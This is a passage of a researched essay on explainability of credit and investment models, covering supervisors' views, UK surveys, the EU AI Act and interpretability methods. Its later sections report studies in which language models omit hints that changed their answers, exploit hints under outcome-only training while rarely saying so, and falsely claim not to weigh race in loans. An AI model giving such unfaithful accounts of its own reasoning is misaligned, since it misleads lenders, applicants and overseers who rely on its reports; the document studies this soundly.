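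Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks think of explaining the model, while supervisors want an explanation of the whole system around it, including who is responsible for the data. They suggest calling these "AI model explainability" and "AI system explainability". The distinction is useful but only partly fits their results. Most of the banks' answers omitted the reasons for an outcome, although those clearly belong to explaining the model. Two of the banks' five sets of answers matched the supervisors' completely or almost completely, so the banks differed among themselves. Some bank staff may also have answered differently because they knew less about the law.

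In the study, uncertainty about requirements also affected a bank's choice of model. One bank used a logistic regression with 10 to 15 variables for credit risk and was reluctant to try anything more complex because it expected approval to take a long time. A supervisor confirmed that a new method would need at least a year and a half, and that a bank must first run such a model in the background for three years. The supervisors said they did not forbid any type of model in principle. Kuiper and colleagues suspect a deadlock in which banks are waiting for supervisors to say what they will allow, while supervisors are waiting to see what banks build.

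These interviews cover one small country, and because they are five years old, they are no guide to which models Dutch banks use now. But the difference in outlook may have lasted. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, which summarizes a recent global survey, notes that regulators, firms and vendors have distinctly different views of the key risks.

### A proposal to permit less explainable models

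To resolve such a deadlock, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would start by asking firms to use inherently explainable models for critical decisions or, failing that, sufficiently informative explanation methods. Developers who prefer a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than simpler challengers under various conditions.

Their more controversial proposal is that a supervisor could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appeared.

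Models that determine a bank's capital would face tighter limits, which could include a higher output floor. Once fully phased in, the current international rules will prevent a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, below 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas. If the formulas give $100 billion and a neural network gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, which requires $5.8 billion of capital at the minimum ratio of 8%. If supervisors set the floor for such models at 85%, the bank would need $6.8 billion. The extra $1 billion would reduce both the bank's gain from using the network and the public's exposure to its errors.

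The argument for waivers is that refusing them also does harm, because a cruder model misjudges more borrowers and a bank that can't use its best estimate of risk may be less safe. The condition for a waiver is also demanding. No supervisor should grant one on the LendingClub data described earlier, where boosted trees barely beat logistic regression and lost to an additive model.

The safeguards may not work. Credit losses appear slowly, so a circuit breaker that responds to defaults may trip a year after the fault begins. By then, a lender that makes 200,000 loans a year would have made another 200,000. Watching for early missed payments would shorten the delay but not remove it. Stability tests show whether a model behaves consistently under the conditions tested, but people most need to understand a model when conditions are new.

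Human oversight is a particularly weak substitute. Supervisors would require more of it because people can't understand the model well, but overseers who don't understand a model have little basis for overruling it. It is also unclear how anyone would show that a model's explainability gap is "limited", since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

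By contrast, the international guidance for insurance supervisors that they summarise suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. It also mentions the option of using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Our lender would then keep its scorecard and run the trees beside it, and staff would investigate whenever the two disagreed. The lender would lose some accuracy, but every decision would still come from a model its staff can read.

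The requirement that a model beat simpler challengers seems the strongest part of the proposal, because it needs no measure of explainability and a supervisor can check the result. The waiver is only as good as the safeguards. Human oversight is the safeguard that would have to replace understanding of the model, but people need that understanding to oversee it.

### What British firms say they understand

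*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms already using AI used some explainability method. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks inputs across the whole model, and SHAP (64%). More than half of these firms used at least three methods. Yet only 34% of firms that used or planned to use AI said they had a "complete understanding" of the technologies, while 46% reported a partial one. The survey attributes this lack of full understanding largely to third-party models.

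The two regulators published a fourth survey in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Adoption had risen from 75% of firms to 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

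The 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI, whereas the 24% concerns systems from vendors, so these figures don't show that understanding fell between the surveys. The latest survey also relies on self-assessments from about 100 firms. A firm that claims complete understanding of a boosted-tree model may mean only that its staff know how boosting works, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. A supervisor would learn more from a prediction test like the one for the risk committee's credit officers.

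### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

The EU AI Act addresses firms' reliance on vendors by placing duties on the vendors. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it when necessary. Both articles apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

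The Act refers to interpreting an output, which is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to the working definition. But Article 14 also calls for overseers to detect anomalies, and showing them how the model works seems a natural way to help them do that.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same, so any difference in people's estimates came from what they saw of the model.

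People who saw the two-input formula were best at anticipating the model's predictions, so the model was more interpretable in the working sense. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the error. The researchers attribute this to the formula giving people too much to take in, so that they overlooked the apartment's unusual features. When the researchers drew attention to those features, the disadvantage largely disappeared.

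The participants were members of the public working online, and loan officers know far more about loans than most people do about apartment prices. Still, the result fits the British experiment in which people who saw a lender's exact rule challenged fewer bad refusals. Later work suggests that explanations help more when the task is hard. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, but on hard ones they made people less likely to accept wrong answers, because checking the answer with an explanation took less effort than solving the maze alone.

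A useful display for a loan officer makes errors easy to find. If someone mistypes a debt-to-income ratio as 400%, the display could show that fewer than one applicant in 1,000 has a ratio this high, which would prompt the officer to check the file. This warning reveals nothing about the model's weights, and the lender could show it with any type of model.

Some lenders have a reason to show officers less. One of the Dutch banks gave its mortgage staff only a traffic-light colour from a logistic regression with about ten variables. It withheld the details so that staff couldn't game the system, for example by adjusting an application until the light turned green. Even there, warnings about unusual inputs would be fairly safe to show, because they don't reveal which changes would improve the result.

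### Portfolio managers

A portfolio manager can learn less about a model from its results than a lender can, because investment returns are so noisy. A lender can compare predictions with outcomes on thousands of loans a year. A CFA Institute worked example uses boosted trees to predict the returns of investment styles, such as buying cheap shares, over a test period of 100 months. Suppose a model like this beat its benchmark by an average of 0.3% a month, and the monthly difference had a standard deviation of 3%. The uncertainty in the average would be 3% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.3%, which is as large as the gain itself. A model with no skill would do at least this well about one time in six. The manager would need 400 months of results, more than 33 years, for the gain to be twice the uncertainty.

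The manager has a stronger reason than the lender to ask whether the model's logic makes sense, because the model's track record can't establish whether it works. But a post-hoc explanation is weak evidence of sound logic. The worked example applies SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots to the trees, and such tools will always show some inputs driving a forecast, even if the model has only learned noise. A manager who sees that "momentum" drove a forecast can easily think of a reason it should have. A better test is to write down which inputs should matter, and in which direction, before looking at the attributions.

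Explanations of individual trades can also hide a risk that many holdings share. Suppose a model chose the 50 shares in a $200 million fund, and the attributions give a different mix of reasons for each, such as a low price relative to earnings or rising margins. Most of the companies borrow heavily, so if interest rates rose by one percentage point, the portfolio might lose 6%, or $12 million. Interest rates appear in none of the 50 explanations because they weren't an input to the model. The manager can find this exposure by stress-testing the holdings, without understanding the model.

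The manager needs to understand the model to know what it would do next. After the fall, it might buy more of the same companies because their prices are lower. Upstart's investors had to guess what its model would do next in 2025, but a fund manager has the model and can test it on data from past periods of rising rates, recording what it would have bought. In most firms, a person can still act on the result. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Fewer than one in ten of the British firms surveyed expected AI agents to execute trades within the next year.

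## When a language model states its own reasons

Validators and portfolio managers have to test a boosted-tree model to work out what it is doing, whereas a language model will write out reasons for its decision on request. Our lender could paste the declined applicant's file into a language model and get back this credit memo: "Decline. Debt payments take 40% of income, the applicant has missed a payment, and two years of credit history is too short to offset either." Every fact in the memo is correct, a loan officer would accept the reasoning, and the applicant could understand it. But nobody at the lender can follow how the network arrived at the decision.

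Suppose an analyst reruns the model on altered files. The model still declines the application when the analyst cuts the debt ratio to 20, deletes the missed payment and extends the history to 15 years, all at once. It approves the application when the analyst leaves the figures alone and rewrites the applicant's covering statement in more formal English. The reasons in the memo could justify a refusal, but they did not cause the model to refuse.

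Whether this model is explainable depends on whether the definition requires faithfulness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count justification as part of explaining, so on a loose reading of their definition, a fluent memo makes the model highly explainable. Under Gilpin and colleagues' stricter standard, the memo does not make the model explainable, because anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong result for the first rerun. The working definition requires reasons for the model's output, and a consideration that played no part in the output isn't one of them. When US lenders refuse credit, Regulation B requires them to give reasons based on the factors they actually considered. They have more freedom with internal memos, because the American model-risk guidance of April 2026 leaves out generative AI.

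### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Reasons written after a decision therefore can't have influenced it. In their LendingClub experiment, AlMarri and colleagues asked the model for a probability of repayment and then a brief explanation. The explanation could be accurate only if the model, while writing it, drew again on the considerations behind the probability.

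Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The steps in it only sometimes affect the answer, and researchers can test a step by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way, on tasks that included judging sentiment and solving maths problems. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when deleted. In o4-mini, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% did on five of the six tasks, but only 24% did on medical questions.

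This test can make valid reasons appear irrelevant. For example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 60, three missed payments and one year of history has a z of 1.3 on our scorecard. Without the missed payments z would be −1.1, and with a debt ratio of 30 it would be −0.2. The lender would still decline in either case, so neither reason is necessary for the decision, even though both raised the score.

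*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning to see whether they carry through to what the model writes next. It finds that the role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty. A credit decision with three inputs is easy for a current model, so a lender shouldn't assume that the model's decision depended on the reasoning it wrote.

### Experiments with planted hints

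Even reasoning that affects the answer may leave out something important. Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. In a further test, training that rewarded only the final answer led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A bank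 that trains a model only on whether its credit decisions turn out well could face the same problem.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model acting as judge found that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better. Young also scored the answers with a second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

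| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

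The two methods disagreed most about mentions of the professor's view. The keyword method counted any mention as disclosure, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might note the professor's opinion, appear to work through the problem independently and reach the same answer. Deciding whether that reasoning is faithful requires a judgment about what the model relied on, which is what the experiment was supposed to reveal.

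DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for disclosure. Some answers may also have changed by coincidence, leaving no influence for the reasoning to disclose. Neither study therefore establishes a general rate of faithfulness, but both show that models often omit something that changed their answer, and that how often they do so varies greatly between models and types of hint.

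For a lender, the nearest equivalent to the professor is a note in the file such as "The branch manager knows this family and expects approval." If the note tips the decision, the lender would want the memo to mention it, but the model is more likely to mention it in its reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its final answers. The counts are rough, but a bank that files only the finished memo discards the more informative text.

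*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is partly right, because every readable account leaves things out. The manager's note might lead a model to give more weight to the applicant's steady job, and a memo that cites the job would then be accurate but incomplete. But the lender would have refused the same applicant without the note. An auditor asking why two similar applicants got different decisions needs to know about the note.

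### Language models in lending experiments

The hint experiments use exam questions, whereas Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested mortgage decisions in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They took 1,000 real American applications and made six versions of each, differing only in the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

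The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. When applications indicated race through names instead of an explicit label, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.10 for interest rates. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and did not consider personal characteristics.

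That reply was a fluent but false statement about the model's own behaviour. The experiment can't show whether the model would have given false reasons for individual refusals, because the researchers prompted it to return only a decision and a rate. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. The researchers found and reduced the disparity by comparing outcomes, as Krishnan recommends, without understanding the network.

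A model's general statements about how a single input affects its predictions are unreliable too. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral impact on a financial prediction, such as whether a company would go bankrupt. They then compared the replies with the direction of each input's SHAP values. Guessing would match a third of the time. Asking for a rationale as well helped slightly, but the best model still averaged 57.2% and the worst 29.4%.

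Part of the mismatch may come from the question, which asked what impact the input would have on the task, not how the model used it. The models also predicted poorly, two of them worse than chance on one task, and such a weak pattern is hard to describe. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the replies reflect the names of the inputs, since a word like "profit" sounds positive however the model uses the number. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this effect.

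*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models self-consistent, describes how to check the reasons in an individual memo, which neither experiment does. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. The analyst at the start of this section did much the same. The test exposes false reasons but not missing ones, because the tester changes only the factors the model mentioned.

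*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but are often missing from their stated reasons. Seven models decided up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and explained each decision. Another language model read a sample of the applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, the researchers created two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

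In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. A reviewer who read either memo alone would have found nothing wrong with it. Across the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

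Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, mostly without citing gender. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Training a model to reason didn't obviously help, because the reasoning model QwQ-32B and a similar model without that training had the same number of uncited factors in the loan test.

The method also has limitations. It can find only factors that a person or model has proposed, and altering a sentence may change more than the researchers intended. The method counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. It could therefore miss a case where a model writes that religion played no part in its decision but still gives it weight.

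Arcuschin and colleagues found that where race and ethnicity had an effect missing from the models' stated reasons, it favoured minority applicants. Bowen and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction with models from 2023 and early 2024. The studies used different prompts as well as different models, so they don't establish a trend. All of these models are older than the ones lenders can buy now. A lender would have to run such tests on its own model with its own prompt, and repeat them whenever either changes.

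### Looking inside the network

Researchers can study the numbers a language model computes instead of relying on what it writes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify what the parts of a trained network do and how they produce its output. Researchers find features inside the network, trace how they combine, and intervene to test the resulting account.

A feature is a piece of information that the network represents, such as "this text concerns credit risk". The numbers that a layer of the network computes for a given text are its activations, and each comes from a unit called a neuron. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons have to record three facts about an applicant:

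- a late payment, as the activations (1, 0)
- a new job, as (−0.5, 0.87)
- a recent move, as (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three facts, so a researcher can learn little from its value alone. But a researcher who knows the three patterns can compare the activations with each one by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a late payment alone, this gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the late payment. This works only if few facts are present at once. If all three are present, the activations add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

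In a real network nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, learns them from many examples of the activations x:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

It converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths h, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations as x′. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b to minimise

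‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given text, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

Researchers can use patching to trace how parts of the network combine. They run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and see how much the output moves toward that of the first. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried this at Barclays on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as one about how revenue growth affects a company's share price. A few components in two of the model's 12 layers did most to favour the right word, while some in the layer between them worked against it.

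#### Steering a credit-risk feature

In their main finance example, Tatsat and Shater intervened in the workings of Google's small model Gemma-2B. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, and feature 471 seemed to concern credit risk. They asked the model to rate sentences from financial news on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". People had already rated the same sentences by what they implied for a company's financial health or its ability to repay debt. The researchers compared the model's normal ratings with those it gave when they strengthened feature 471, a technique called steering.

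With steering, the model correctly rated 953 "very positive" sentences, up from 654. It mislabeled 473 others as "somewhat positive", down from 769, and mislabeled 36 neutral sentences the same way, down from 132. Tatsat and Shater report that accuracy improved in every category.

This is evidence that the feature affects the ratings, which nobody could learn from a list of active features alone. It is weaker evidence that the feature means "credit risk". Much of the gain came from moving ratings from "somewhat positive" to "very positive", and strengthening some other feature might have done that too. A comparison with several unrelated features would help settle the question. The experiment also shows what happens when someone artificially strengthens the feature, which may differ from how the model normally uses it.

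Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that tracing components by hand is infeasible in very large models, and that many internal features don't correspond to financial concepts people recognise. Finding an influential component may not reveal how a credit score affected a decision, so they expect banks to need methods such as SHAP as well.

#### A race signal that leaves decisions unchanged

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied steering to mortgage decisions. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper presents their own views. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented applications to Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%, and the two applications received different decisions in only 22 pairs.

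The names did affect the model's internal activations. The researchers subtracted the activations for each white-name application from those for its Black-name counterpart and averaged the results. This average difference grew through almost all of the 48 layers and nearly vanished in the last. They then added multiples of it to the activations in the middle layers while the model processed 32 approved applications with white names. At the highest multiple, 40, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Shifting the activations for refused Black-name applications in the opposite direction produced hardly any approvals. Differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect, so a change of name alone doesn't explain the result.

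The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so steering at 40 times that difference disturbed the network far more than any name would. The experiment shows that the network contains a race signal that could reverse its decisions, but not that the signal does so in ordinary use. Steering worked best on approved applicants with Black names in Qwen2.5, but it produced no reliable reversals in Llama 3.1.

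In ordinary use, a memo from this model that didn't mention race would probably have been faithful, because names made no measurable difference to its decisions. The lender could have had an accurate reason for each of the 3,000 decisions without knowing about the signal.

Tripathy and Buckmann could push the model in a direction that changed its decisions, but they couldn't break that direction down into parts they could name. When they searched four layers with sparse autoencoders, they found no feature that represented race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

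### Interpretability without a readable design

Researchers call this work interpretability although they do it after training, on networks that nobody designed to be readable. The label has an untidy history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how researchers in language technology were already studying the insides of their models when a separate community formed around the name "mechanistic interpretability". They distinguish four uses of "mechanistic":

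- In the strict technical use, the research must support a claim about cause and effect.
- In a looser technical use, any study of a model's internals qualifies.
- In a narrow cultural use, the word refers to the newer community.
- In a broad cultural use, it covers the whole field of interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between the two communities, but for a bank the technical difference matters most. Tatsat and Shater's steering of feature 471 meets the strict standard, because they changed something inside the model and measured the effect. Their search of a catalogue for features labelled "credit risk" meets only the looser one. A vendor could truthfully describe either method as mechanistic interpretability, so a validator should ask what the vendor changed inside the model and how the output responded.

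Tatsat and Shater contrast mechanistic interpretability with post-hoc explanation. But mechanistic interpretability is also post-hoc in its timing because, like SHAP, it applies a separate method to a finished model. SHAP estimates how inputs affect the output, while a sparse autoencoder, a mechanistic tool, describes what happens inside the model between input and output. The usual contrast between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations therefore combines the question of whether a model is readable by design with the question of whether an account describes the model's workings or only its outputs.

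The working definition of "interpretable" concerns how far a person can understand the model. If the word just meant "simple by design", making an existing language model more interpretable would be impossible by definition. People can come to understand a network better without changing any of its weights, much as a validator can with an inherited scorecard. Rudin could reply that a sparse autoencoder is just another second model built to account for a black box. That is fair, and her warning applies, because the rebuilt activations x′ never match x exactly and the features may miss something that matters.

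The feature labels need checking too. To label feature 471, Tatsat and Shater strengthened it while Gemma-2B completed a sentence about the meaning of the word "X", and took the reply as a description of the feature. The label thus again relies on what a language model writes about itself. Steering can test such a label, as rerunning an application can test a memo. But knowing what a few features do wouldn't let a credit officer predict the model's decisions on 20 old applications, which officers could do with the three-input scorecard.
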